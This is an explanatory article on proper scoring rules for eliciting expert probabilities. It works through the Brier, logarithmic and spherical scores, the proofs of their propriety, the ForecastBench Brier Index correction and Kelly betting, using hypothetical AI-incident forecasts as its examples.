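# Proper scoring rules for eliciting expert probabilities about technology risks

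## What scoring rules ask of an expert

A scoring rule is a formula that measures how good a probability forecast was, given the outcome. Meteorologists developed much of the method to check weather forecasts, and statisticians, economists and forecasting websites have since adopted it. Some scoring rules are *proper*, which roughly means that experts can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe. This matters most when a decision has to rest on expert judgement because data are scarce, as is usual with the risks of a new technology.

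### Probabilities as beliefs

Risk analysts have relied on expert probabilities for more than 50 years, according to *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on sea-level rise. The events they study, such as nuclear accidents, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, are rare and severe, so analysts never have enough data and nobody has validated the models. Serious AI incidents present the same difficulty, and AI systems also change so quickly that data on older systems may be of little use in assessing current ones.

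*Elicitation* means getting an expert to state a belief in numbers. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes it as expressing an expert's knowledge of an uncertain quantity as a subjective probability distribution. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the available methods and found little empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost all the choices an organiser has to make.

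"Subjective" here means that the probability describes the expert's degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic way to measure such a belief, which uses bets. A person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. On this account, an expert who gives an event a 3% probability would regard 3 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar. Two experts can name different prices without either reasoning badly, since they may know different things.

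The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems with using real bets to measure beliefs. People may bet to mislead others. A dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, which affects what each will pay for a ticket. Placing the bet can change the probability of the event, as when somebody stakes a large sum on sleeping well and then lies awake. The event may also make the prize worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. A scoring rule doesn't require anyone to take the other side of the bet, but most of these problems remain in some form.

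### A 3% forecast, and what one outcome can show

Suppose an expert privately gives a 3% probability that an AI incident of a defined type will be publicly confirmed by the end of the year. The incident might be a power cut that affects more than a million people and that investigators trace to the actions of an AI system. The details don't change the arithmetic, but somebody has to write them down beforehand. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) ask that every question be defined well enough for the true answer to be determinable, at least in principle. For the AI incident, this means fixing what counts as an incident, whose confirmation counts, and the deadline. An incident that the company involved manages to keep quiet counts as a "no", because the question asks about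 public confirmation. Declaring the outcome by the stated criteria is called *question resolution*.

This is a binary question, with yes and no as the only answers. Forecasts about technology also deal in quantities, such as the score the best AI model will reach by the end of the year on a named benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). One probability cannot answer that kind of question, so the expert states several *quantiles*, which are values that the quantity has a given chance of falling below. An expert who gives 40, 55 and 75 as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles on a benchmark marked out of 100 sees a 10% chance of a best score below 40, a 50% chance of one below 55, and a 10% chance of one above 75. Quantiles need their own scoring formulas, which are also designed to make the honest answer the best one to give.

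Suppose the year ends with no confirmed incident. The expert who said 3% thought this likely, but so did a colleague who said 1% and another who said 10%. An incident would not have refuted the 3% forecast either, since events with a 3% chance do happen. The outcome still provides some evidence. An incident is three times as probable if 3% is the right figure as it is if 1% is, so an observer who sees one should give more weight to the higher figure. A year without one should barely change the observer's view, because the two forecasts gave it probabilities of 97% and 99%. Either way, nobody can look up the "real" probability afterwards. As MacKay (2025) says in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an elementary introduction that starts from a football prediction tournament, forecasters do not know the true probabilities and never can.

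Observers can check a forecaster's probabilities against outcomes over a long run of forecasts. A forecaster shows good *calibration* when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives the standard illustration: it rains on 70% of all the days with a 70% forecast of rain, and likewise for every other forecast value. Forecasters are often poorly calibrated in practice. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained in 7% of the cases where the forecaster had said less than 20%, which is consistent with the forecasts, but in only half of the cases where the forecaster had said 80% or more. Brier concluded that rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but that the forecaster needed to adjust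 his scale.

Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard technical review, therefore describes the goal of forecasting as the greatest possible *sharpness* subject to calibration, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are. For yes-or-no events, sharper forecasts are those closer to 0% and 100%. Experts may be tempted to make their forecasts sharper by exaggerating, so a good scoring rule has to ensure that exaggerating would worsen their expected score.

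### Turning the forecast into a penalty

Scores here are penalties, as in Lindgren's notes, so a lower score is better and 0 is perfect. Gneiting and Raftery, like MacKay, write them as rewards, so a higher score is better. Most of what follows uses two scoring rules.

The *Brier score*, or quadratic score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 3% forecast scores (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009 if the year passes without a confirmed incident, and (0.03 − 1)² = 0.9409 if there is one.

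The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened. The expert gave "no incident" 97%, so the penalty after a quiet year is −ln 0.97, or about 0.030. After an incident it is −ln 0.03, or about 3.507. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The table adds the two colleagues from above.

| Stated probability | Brier, no incident | Brier, incident | Logarithmic, no incident | Logarithmic, incident |
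|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 | 0.030 | 3.507 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

Under both rules, the expert who said 3% comes second whether or not an incident occurs, even if 3% is exactly the right probability. The colleague who said 1% has the lowest penalty if there is no incident, and the colleague who said 10% has the lowest if there is one. A score on a single question is therefore weak evidence of who the better forecaster is, and distinguishing skill from luck takes scores from many questions.

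A scoring rule can still be useful for a single question, because it influences what the expert says before the outcome is known. The expert faces two possible penalties and has a belief about how likely each one is. The *expected penalty* is the sum of the two penalties, each multiplied by the probability the expert assigns to it. An expert who wants to do well will state the number that makes this sum smallest, and the formula determines whether that number matches what the expert believes.

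The most natural formula fails. Let the penalty be the plain distance between forecast and outcome, so that a forecast of 70% costs 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it does not. Consider an expert who believes 70%. If this expert reports a probability *q*, the expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 0.3 × *q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*.

The sum falls steadily as *q* rises. An honest report of *q* = 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of *q* = 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30, so the expert does best to say 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, includes as an exercise the general result that under this rule the best report is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it. The effect would be especially bad for questions about rare risks. An expert who believes 3% and one who believes 40% would both say 0%, so whoever asked them would get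 the same reassurance from both.

Squaring the distance removes the incentive to claim certainty. For an expert who believes the probability is 70%, the expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Any report other than 70% has a higher expected penalty. Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, whatever probability experts believe, they get the best expected score only by reporting it.

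A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a lower expected penalty than the expert's true belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The distinction matters because a rule that gives every forecaster a penalty of 1, whatever they report, is proper but provides no incentive to report honestly. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

### Weather forecasts and rational decisions

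In 1950, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau set out to stop forecasters from gaming their grades. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Under the existing schemes, he wrote, a forecaster could resort to "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the grade than to predict the weather. He wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way", and he thought that probability forecasts made one possible.

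Brier added up the squared errors for every category, both rain and no rain, so his original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure for a yes-or-no event. He calculated it for ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell them apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to improve his score by writing down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, would be "fooling nobody but himself". Some colleagues at the Bureau objected to the score at first. Brier attributed most of the objections to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at learning how seldom anybody could forecast rain with much confidence.

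The logarithmic score came from the statistician I. J. Good, who gave a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in Cambridge in September 1951 on how probability theory relates to rational behaviour. The paper appeared in 1952, and a later collection reprints it as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. In it Good proposed a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of propriety at least as far back as this paper, and believe that Winkler and Murphy coined the term "proper" in 1968. According to the Alignment Forum page *scoring rules*, every score on the forecasting platform Metaculus is a version of the logarithmic rule.

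### What the guarantee assumes

Under a proper scoring rule, honesty minimises the expected penalty, but this makes a real expert honest only under certain conditions. The expert must care only about the expected score, so that a penalty of 2 is exactly twice as unwelcome as a penalty of 1. A bonus for passing a threshold breaks this condition because, as MacKay notes, a non-linear function of a proper score is generally improper. The expert must also be rewarded on their own score alone, with no prize for finishing ahead of other experts. They must have no *outside stake*, meaning anything they gain or lose from the forecast or the outcome apart from the score. An employee of the company whose AI system is in question has such a stake, and so does a researcher whose funding depends on how worried people are. Lastly, the outcome must become known, by the stated criteria and soon enough for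 the expert to care about the score. Brier's colleagues were forecasting rain over six-hour periods, so they soon learned the outcome.

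## Why a strictly proper rule rewards the honest probability

Take an expert who meets all of these conditions, so that only the expected penalty matters. The expert believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. Write S(*q*, 1) for the penalty if the event happens and S(*q*, 0) for the penalty if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

E(*q*; *p*) = *p* × S(*q*, 1) + (1 − *p*) × S(*q*, 0).

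In this notation, a rule is proper if E(*p*; *p*) ≤ E(*q*; *p*) for every belief *p* and every report *q*, and strictly proper if the two sides are also equal only when *q* = *p*. The condition has to hold for every belief because whoever chooses the rule doesn't know what the expert thinks. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

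### What a false report costs

For the Brier score the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which multiplies out to *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*. Adding and subtracting *p*² turns this into

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term depends only on the expert's belief, so the report can't change it. The first term is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. An expert who believes 3% expects a penalty of 0.0291 from an honest report. Reporting 1% adds 0.0004 to that, and reporting 10% adds 0.0049.

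For the logarithmic score the expected penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Subtracting what an honest report would cost leaves the excess

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. To show that it is never negative, use the fact that ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1 for every positive *x*, with equality only at *x* = 1. Turning both fractions upside down gives minus the excess, and applying the inequality to each logarithm shows that

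*p* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ (*q* − *p*) + (*p* − *q*) = 0.

So the excess is at least zero, and it is exactly zero only when both fractions equal 1, meaning *q* = *p*.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat errors differently. If the expert who believes 3% says either 1% or 5%, the report is off by two percentage points, and the Brier score adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty in both cases. The logarithmic score adds 0.013 for saying 1% but only 0.005 for saying 5%. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that if swapping belief and report never changes this excess on a yes-or-no question, the excess must be a multiple of (*q* − *p*)². The Brier score is therefore essentially the only proper rule for such questions with this symmetry.

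Another well-known strictly proper rule, the *spherical score*, comes from psychology. Its penalty is 1 − *r*/√(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), where *r* is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The 3% forecast has √(0.03² + 0.97²) = 0.9705, so it scores 1 − 0.97/0.9705 = 0.0005 without an incident and 1 − 0.03/0.9705 = 0.969 with one. The proof is geometric, with the belief drawn as an arrow from the origin to (*p*, 1 − *p*) and the report as an arrow to (*q*, 1 − *q*). Dividing by the square root scales the report arrow to length 1, so only its direction affects the penalty, and the expected penalty is lowest when the two arrows point the same way.

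### A curve and its tangents

The same construction underlies these three proofs. It starts from the expected penalty of an honest expert, H(*p*) = E(*p*; *p*). For the Brier score this is *p*(1 − *p*). Its graph is a dome that rises from zero at a belief of 0% to 0.25 at 50%, then falls back to zero at 100%. An honest expert who is nearly sure of the answer expects a small penalty, and one who thinks the event is as likely as not expects the largest.

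For a fixed report, say 3%, the graph of expected penalty against the expert's belief is a straight line, because the expected penalty is an average of two fixed numbers, weighted by that belief. The line runs from 0.0009 at the left edge, where the expert is sure there will be no incident, to 0.9409 at the right edge, where the expert is sure there will be one. It touches the dome at a belief of 3% and lies above it everywhere else. The gap is (*q* − *p*)², the same excess as before. Every other report has its own line, which touches the dome where the belief equals that report.

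Each report corresponds to one of these lines, and the expert wants the line that is lowest at their belief, *p*. The dome is *concave*, meaning that it bends downwards throughout, so all its tangents lie on or above it. None of them can therefore be lower at *p* than the one that touches the dome there, which is the line for the honest report.

Any other concave curve would do as well. Choose a curve H over the interval from 0 to 1, draw the tangent at each *q*, and read the two penalties off the ends of that tangent:

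S(*q*, 1) = H(*q*) + (1 − *q*)H′(*q*) and S(*q*, 0) = H(*q*) − *q*H′(*q*),

where H′ is the slope. Starting from H(*q*) = *q*(1 − *q*), with slope 1 − 2*q*, these formulas give (1 − *q*)² and *q*², which is the Brier score again. The logarithmic score comes from the curve −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), known as the Shannon entropy, and the spherical score from 1 − √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

The construction also produces every proper rule, apart from some technical exceptions involving infinite penalties. Under any proper rule, the honest expected penalty at each belief is the lowest of all the straight lines at that point. Taking the lowest line at every point gives a concave curve, and the lines are its tangents. According to Border's lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, which give a short proof, McCarthy stated this result without one. Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis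 to generalise it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971). Savage gave his own version the same year, and Gneiting and Raftery later made that version rigorous and extended the theorem to outcomes of any kind, including continuous quantities.

If part of the curve is straight, all the reports along that part share one tangent, and the expert has no reason to prefer the honest one. The rule is then proper but not strictly proper. The *zero-one rule*, for example, gives a penalty of 0 if the forecast was on the right side of 50% and 1 if it was on the wrong side. Its curve is two straight lines that meet in a peak at 50%, so an expert who believes the probability is 3% expects the same penalty from reporting 40%.

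A concave curve isn't enough to make a rule reward honesty, as Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) point out in *Properization* with the example of absolute error, the plain-distance rule that rewards claims of certainty. An expert who reports honestly under that rule expects a penalty of 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is concave and is the same curve as for Brier's original two-category score. But the line for a report of 70%, which runs from 0.7 down to 0.3, crosses the curve at a belief of 70% instead of just touching it, and at that belief the line for a report of 100% lies below the curve.

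When there are more than two outcomes, absolute error can even favour probabilities that make no sense. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3. A person who gives every colour a probability of zero has a total error of only 1, even though one of the colours must come up.

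### Choosing a rule means choosing which decisions matter

Infinitely many scoring rules are proper. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) links scoring rules to simple decisions between two actions, which gives us a way to think about choosing among them.

Levinstein explains the idea with an umbrella. Suppose carrying one causes 1 unit of discomfort if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home causes 4 if it rains and none if it stays dry. Carrying the umbrella then has the lower expected discomfort if the probability of rain is above 2/5. Rain causes at least 1 unit of discomfort whatever the person does, so the avoidable discomfort is 3 units for getting caught without the umbrella and 2 for carrying it needlessly. Dividing each by their sum gives 3/5 and 2/5.

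These losses define a simple scoring rule. A forecast of 2/5 or less incurs a penalty of 3/5 if it rains, a higher forecast incurs 2/5 if it doesn't, and otherwise there is no penalty. The rule is proper because a person who acts on their true belief takes the action with the lowest expected penalty. It isn't strictly proper because all forecasts on the same side of 2/5 lead to the same action.

Most forecasts inform more than one decision. Suppose the AI incident is a large power cut, and a hospital can spend 2 million dollars on generators that would save it a loss of 100 million. It should buy them if the probability of the power cut is above 2%. Other organisations might have thresholds of 0.5% or 30%, depending on how expensive their precautions are. We can build a scoring rule by weighting the penalty at each threshold by how likely such a decision is to arise and how much is at stake,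 then adding up the weighted penalties. By Schervish's theorem, the sum is always a proper rule, and it is strictly proper if no range of thresholds has zero weight. Essentially every proper rule for yes-or-no questions can be built this way.

This also explains why dishonesty worsens the expert's expected score. A false report changes only those decisions whose thresholds lie between the belief *p* and the report *q*. If the expert who believes 3% says 1%, the hospital doesn't buy its generators, although it should given the expert's belief. At each threshold *t* in between, the expected loss from the wrong decision is the distance between *t* and *p*, multiplied by the weight. For a constant weight of 2, adding up these losses from *p* to *q* gives exactly (*q* − *p*)², the Brier excess.

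Levinstein gives the weights behind the three rules. Only the relative sizes of the weights within a row matter, since multiplying them all by the same number just rescales the penalties.

| Rule | Weight at threshold *t* | At 2% | At 50% | Ratio of 2% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 1 / (*t*(1 − *t*)) | 51.0 | 4 | 12.8 |
| Spherical | 1 / (2*t*² − 2*t* + 1)^(3/2) | 1.06 | 2.83 | 0.38 |

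The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. The logarithmic score gives far more weight to those near 0% and 100%, which is why its penalties have no upper limit. The spherical score gives more weight to those in the middle. The weight at each threshold is how sharply the dome bends there. The zero-one rule's tent bends only at its peak, so the rule corresponds to a single decision with a threshold of 50%.

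Levinstein says that something like the logarithmic score is suitable for the chance that his house will burn down, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% would change how much he'd pay for insurance. But he would treat one in a million and one in ten million the same, while the logarithmic score gives thresholds ever more weight as they approach zero. For rain he prefers the spherical score, because decisions about picnics and baseball tickets depend mostly on whether rain is more likely than not. By the same reasoning, a regulator who takes precautions at probabilities of around 1% or 2% should be uneasy about a rule that gives those thresholds no more weight than thresholds of 50%.

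Waghmare and Ziegel note that the choice of proper rule can also change which of two imperfect forecasters ranks higher, however many forecasts are scored. This isn't a defect in either rule, since one forecaster may be more reliable for decisions at low thresholds and the other for decisions at middling ones.

The argument from decisions assumes, as Levinstein acknowledges, that neither the action nor the belief affects whether the event happens. This holds for the hospital, because its generators don't prevent the power cut, but not for a regulator that reads a forecast and then orders the company to fix its system.

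### Which changes keep a rule proper

Organisers often want to adjust a score, for instance to make it easier to read. They can safely multiply it by a positive constant or add a constant. They can also add an amount that depends on the outcome, as long as it doesn't depend on the forecast. If everyone's penalty rises by 1 whenever there is an incident, an expert who believes the probability is 3% expects an extra penalty of 0.03 whatever they report, so their best report stays the same. Adding two proper rules together is also safe.

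A strictly proper rule stops rewarding the honest probability if its penalty is multiplied by a weight that differs between outcomes. Suppose an agency worries more about missed incidents than about false alarms, so it multiplies the Brier penalty by 10 whenever an incident occurs. As Brehmer and Gneiting discuss, the best report is then the expert's belief after multiplying each outcome's probability by its weight and rescaling so that the total is 1. For an expert who believes the probability of an incident is 3%, this gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.97), or about 24%. An agency that wants to emphasise rare events should instead put more weight on low probability thresholds, which leaves honesty optimal.

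Brehmer and Gneiting also describe a general repair, which they call *properization*. The organiser asks for the expert's real belief, works out which report would be best for someone with that belief under the faulty rule, and scores that report. Under the agency's rule, the expert would say 3% and the agency would score it as 24%. Honesty is then optimal because the organiser already makes the adjustment the expert would otherwise have made. But the repair can't restore information that the faulty rule never used. Applied to absolute error, it produces the zero-one rule, which is proper but gives no incentive to distinguish 3% from 40%.

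*Skill scores*, which meteorologists use to compare forecasts made in easier and harder conditions, have a similar problem. A typical skill score divides the forecaster's average Brier score by that of a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain, and subtracts the result from 1. The divisor depends on the outcomes, so the skill score is generally improper. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery corrected a 2004 paper that claimed the Brier skill score is proper.

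Transforming the score nonlinearly, such as by taking its square root or paying prizes that aren't linear in it, can also make a proper rule improper. The transformation can preserve the order of any two scores and still change which report has the best expected score, because the average of the square roots is not the square root of the average.

### The Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, made this mistake in 2026. It runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of AI models and people. The leaderboard then gave a Brier score of 0.086 to superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 0.103 to the best AI models. In a post on the institute's site, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argued that these numbers mean little to most readers because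 their units are squared probabilities. They proposed the *Brier Index*:

Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

On this index, perfect foresight scores 100%, saying 50% every time scores 50%, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0%. The superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best models 67.9%. Somebody who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't would favor the correct outcome every time but score only 51%, so the index isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right.

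The post originally claimed that the index was strictly proper because it always preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader objected in the comments that this argument works for linear changes of scale but not for every change that preserves order, and cited the case of a single question. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error, withdrew the claim and published an addendum on 5 March 2026, in which it thanked Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti for pointing out the error.

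With only one question, there is nothing to average, so the square root cancels the square and the index becomes 100 × (1 − |*q* − outcome|). This index falls linearly as absolute error rises, so it rewards exaggeration just as absolute error does. An expert who believes the probability is 3% expects an index of 94.2% from reporting 3% and 97% from reporting 0%.

The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows. With many independent questions, the average Brier score will probably be close to its expected value, so the square root has little randomness to distort. Kučinskas and colleagues calculated the best report for ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, and found it was very close to the truth. Working through the sum gives a best report of about 72%.

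This is less reassuring for rare events. Take ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 3%. Honest reports give an expected index of about 89.2%, while reporting 0% on all ten gives 91.2%. Reporting 0% remains the best choice until there are about 60 such questions. This is because often none of the events happens, and the square root then magnifies the penalty for even a small honest forecast, so that a Brier score of 0.0009 lowers the index by three points. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions from many fields, so the distortion there should be small. But a panel asked about a dozen unlikely AI incidents would have good reason to report 0% for all of them.

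The correction didn't change the leaderboard. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores over all the questions before taking the square root. A lower average always gives a higher index, so the order stays the same for any given set of forecasts. If the institute had converted each question's score separately and then averaged, it would have been ranking by average absolute error, which can produce a different order.

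The change of scale did move one published figure, the institute's estimate of when AI models would match superforecasters. The institute had made this estimate by extending a straight line through past results. The line gave March 2027 with the Brier score and May 2027 with the index, because a straight trend on one scale is curved on the other. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, reports that the institute claimed in July 2026 that AI models had already matched superforecasters.

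## The logarithmic score and the cost of near-certain errors

Averages and totals of logarithmic scores have a more direct meaning than the Brier averages behind ForecastBench's ranking, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers inside them. If an expert gave probabilities of 97%, 60% and 50% to the outcomes that occurred on three unrelated questions, the penalties are 0.030, 0.511 and 0.693, which add up to 1.234. The product of the three probabilities is 0.291, and −ln 0.291 is also 1.234. The total penalty is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability that the expert's forecasts gave to all the outcomes together.

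The total logarithmic penalty depends on the product of the probabilities an expert gave to the outcomes that occurred. If one of those probabilities is 0%, the product is zero and the penalty is infinite, however good the expert's other forecasts are. Errors just short of certainty add a large but finite penalty, as the table shows.

| Probability given to the favoured answer | Logarithmic, if right | Logarithmic, if wrong | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong |
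|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.000001 | 0.9980 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

Each extra nine in a forecast, as in moving from 99% to 99.9%, adds 2.303 to the logarithmic penalty for being wrong. The Brier penalty for being wrong is already 0.98 at 99% and can rise by only another 0.02. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves a forecaster's logarithmic score by 0.009 if they are right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong.

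The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but they differ in how much they penalize an expert who believes a risk is 1% and reports 0.1% to sound decisive. Under the Brier score, this misstatement adds 0.00008 to the expected penalty, less than a hundredth of the 0.01 added when an expert who believes 50% reports 60%. Under the logarithmic score, the same two misstatements add 0.014 and 0.020. The Brier score therefore gives experts almost no reason to think hard about whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%.

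### Fifty rare events

In a hypothetical example, four forecasters assess 50 independent events, such as different kinds of AI incident that might occur in a given year. Each forecaster gives every event the same probability, and exactly one event happens.

| Report on every event | Total logarithmic penalty | Total Brier penalty | Probability given to the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.90 | 0.980 | 0.74% |
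| 5% | 5.51 | 1.025 | 0.41% |
| 0.1% | 6.96 | 0.998 | 0.095% |
| 0% | infinite | 1.000 | 0 |

The forecaster who said 2% receives a penalty of −ln 0.98 on each of the 49 questions where the event did not happen, for a total of 0.99, and a penalty of −ln 0.02, or 3.91, on the one where it did. For the forecaster who said 0.1%, the corresponding penalties are 0.05 and 6.91. The two forecasters' totals differ by 2.05, so the record is e^2.05, or about 7.8, times as probable under the 2% forecasts as under the 0.1% forecasts.

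The Brier totals of 0.980 and 0.998 are almost equal because the one event that happened adds nearly a full point to both, and the other questions add next to nothing. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who said 5% even finishes behind the one who called all 50 events impossible, because the penalties for small overestimates on 49 questions outweigh the advantage of having said 5% rather than 0% on the event that happened. The logarithmic score reverses the order of these two forecasters.

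A single event changes this comparison greatly. If none of the 50 events had happened, the total logarithmic penalty would have been 0.05 for the 0.1% forecaster and 1.01 for the 2% forecaster, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.6 in favour of 0.1%. There would be no events 36% of the time even if 2% were exactly right, so it takes many more than 50 such questions to tell the two forecasters apart reliably. A second event would have raised the likelihood ratio in favour of 2% from 7.8 to about 159.

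### Betting and likelihood

A gambler's wealth multiplies in the same way if they keep reinvesting it. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet on each of the 50 events in turn and pays 50 times the stake if the event happens and 50/49 times the stake if it doesn't. These odds are fair if the probability is 2%. Two gamblers start with a dollar each. For every bet, each gambler divides all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign.

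The gambler who believes 2% puts 2 cents on the event and 98 cents on its absence, and gets back a dollar either way. The gambler who believes 0.1% puts nearly everything on the event's absence and gains 1.9% each time it doesn't happen. After 49 such gains, this gambler has $2.56. When the event then happens, the gambler loses 95% of that and is left with 13 cents. The first gambler still has a dollar, 7.8 times as much.

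The ratio would be 7.8 whatever odds the bookmaker offered. Each bet multiplies a gambler's wealth by the odds on the outcome that occurs and by the share of the money staked on it. Both gamblers get the same odds, so the ratio depends only on their shares, which are their probabilities. A gambler who stakes nothing on an outcome that occurs has nothing left to bet on the next question, which corresponds to the infinite penalty.

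John Kelly worked out the mathematics of such betting in 1956. A gambler who splits the money according to the true probabilities has the highest expected logarithm of wealth, and so the fastest long-run growth. This follows from the strict propriety of the logarithmic score, since the logarithm of wealth is minus the total penalty plus a term that depends only on the odds. By contrast, consider a gambler who wants to maximise expected money and gives the event a 3% probability. At the odds above, this gambler expects to get back $1.50 for each dollar staked on the event and 99 cents for each dollar staked against it, and so would bet everything on the event despite believing there was a 97% chance of immediate ruin.

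The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability it gave to the observed data. The total logarithmic penalty is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, so choosing the forecasts with the lowest penalty is the same as *maximum likelihood estimation*, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as the foundation of classical parametric inference. The ratio of two likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*, the number by which an observer should multiply the odds between two theories after seeing the data. An observer who thought the 2% and 0.1% forecasters equally likely to be right should now put the odds at 7.8 to 1 in favor of the 2% forecaster, a probability of 89%. Gneiting and Raftery credit Good with noticing that the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which he called the *weight of evidence*, is the difference between two logarithmic scores.

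### Looking only at the probability of what happened

A forecast on a yes-or-no question is a single number, because the probability of "yes" determines the probability of "no". With three or more outcomes, a scoring rule can also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. The Brier score does, because it squares the error on every outcome. The logarithmic score is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. Apart from changes of scale, it is the only strictly proper rule with this property when there are at least three outcomes.

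The proof is short if the penalty is a smooth function. Let f(*x*) be the penalty when the forecaster gave probability *x* to what happened, and consider an expert with beliefs *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The expert could shift a sliver of probability from the first outcome to the second. For each unit shifted, the expected penalty changes by

*p*₂f′(*p*₂) − *p*₁f′(*p*₁),

where f′ is the slope of f. At an honest report this must be zero, or else a small shift one way or the other would lower the expected penalty. So *p*f′(*p*) has the same value for any two probabilities that leave some room for a third, and hence for all probabilities. The only functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, plus a constant. With two outcomes, the argument compares only *p* with 1 − *p*, which leaves room for the Brier score and many others.

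Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this result in 1966. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows that it holds even without the smoothness assumption, and argues that a measure of accuracy ought to be local. In his example, someone tosses a possibly biased coin and, if it lands tails, also rolls a possibly biased die. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 70%. For tails followed by a six, Amy says 10% and Beatrice 15%, which leaves 20% and 15% for tails followed by any other number. The coin lands heads. Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors over all three outcomes, gives Amy a penalty of 0.140 and Beatrice 0.135. Because they gave heads the same probability, the difference comes entirely from their forecasts for the die, which was not rolled.

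A non-local rule can also give the better score to the forecaster who gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Suppose one expert gives three outcomes 50%, 50% and 0%, another gives them 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%, and the first outcome occurs. The Brier penalties are 0.50 and 0.45, so the second expert scores better. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, remarks that students would probably consider such a result unfair in an exam.

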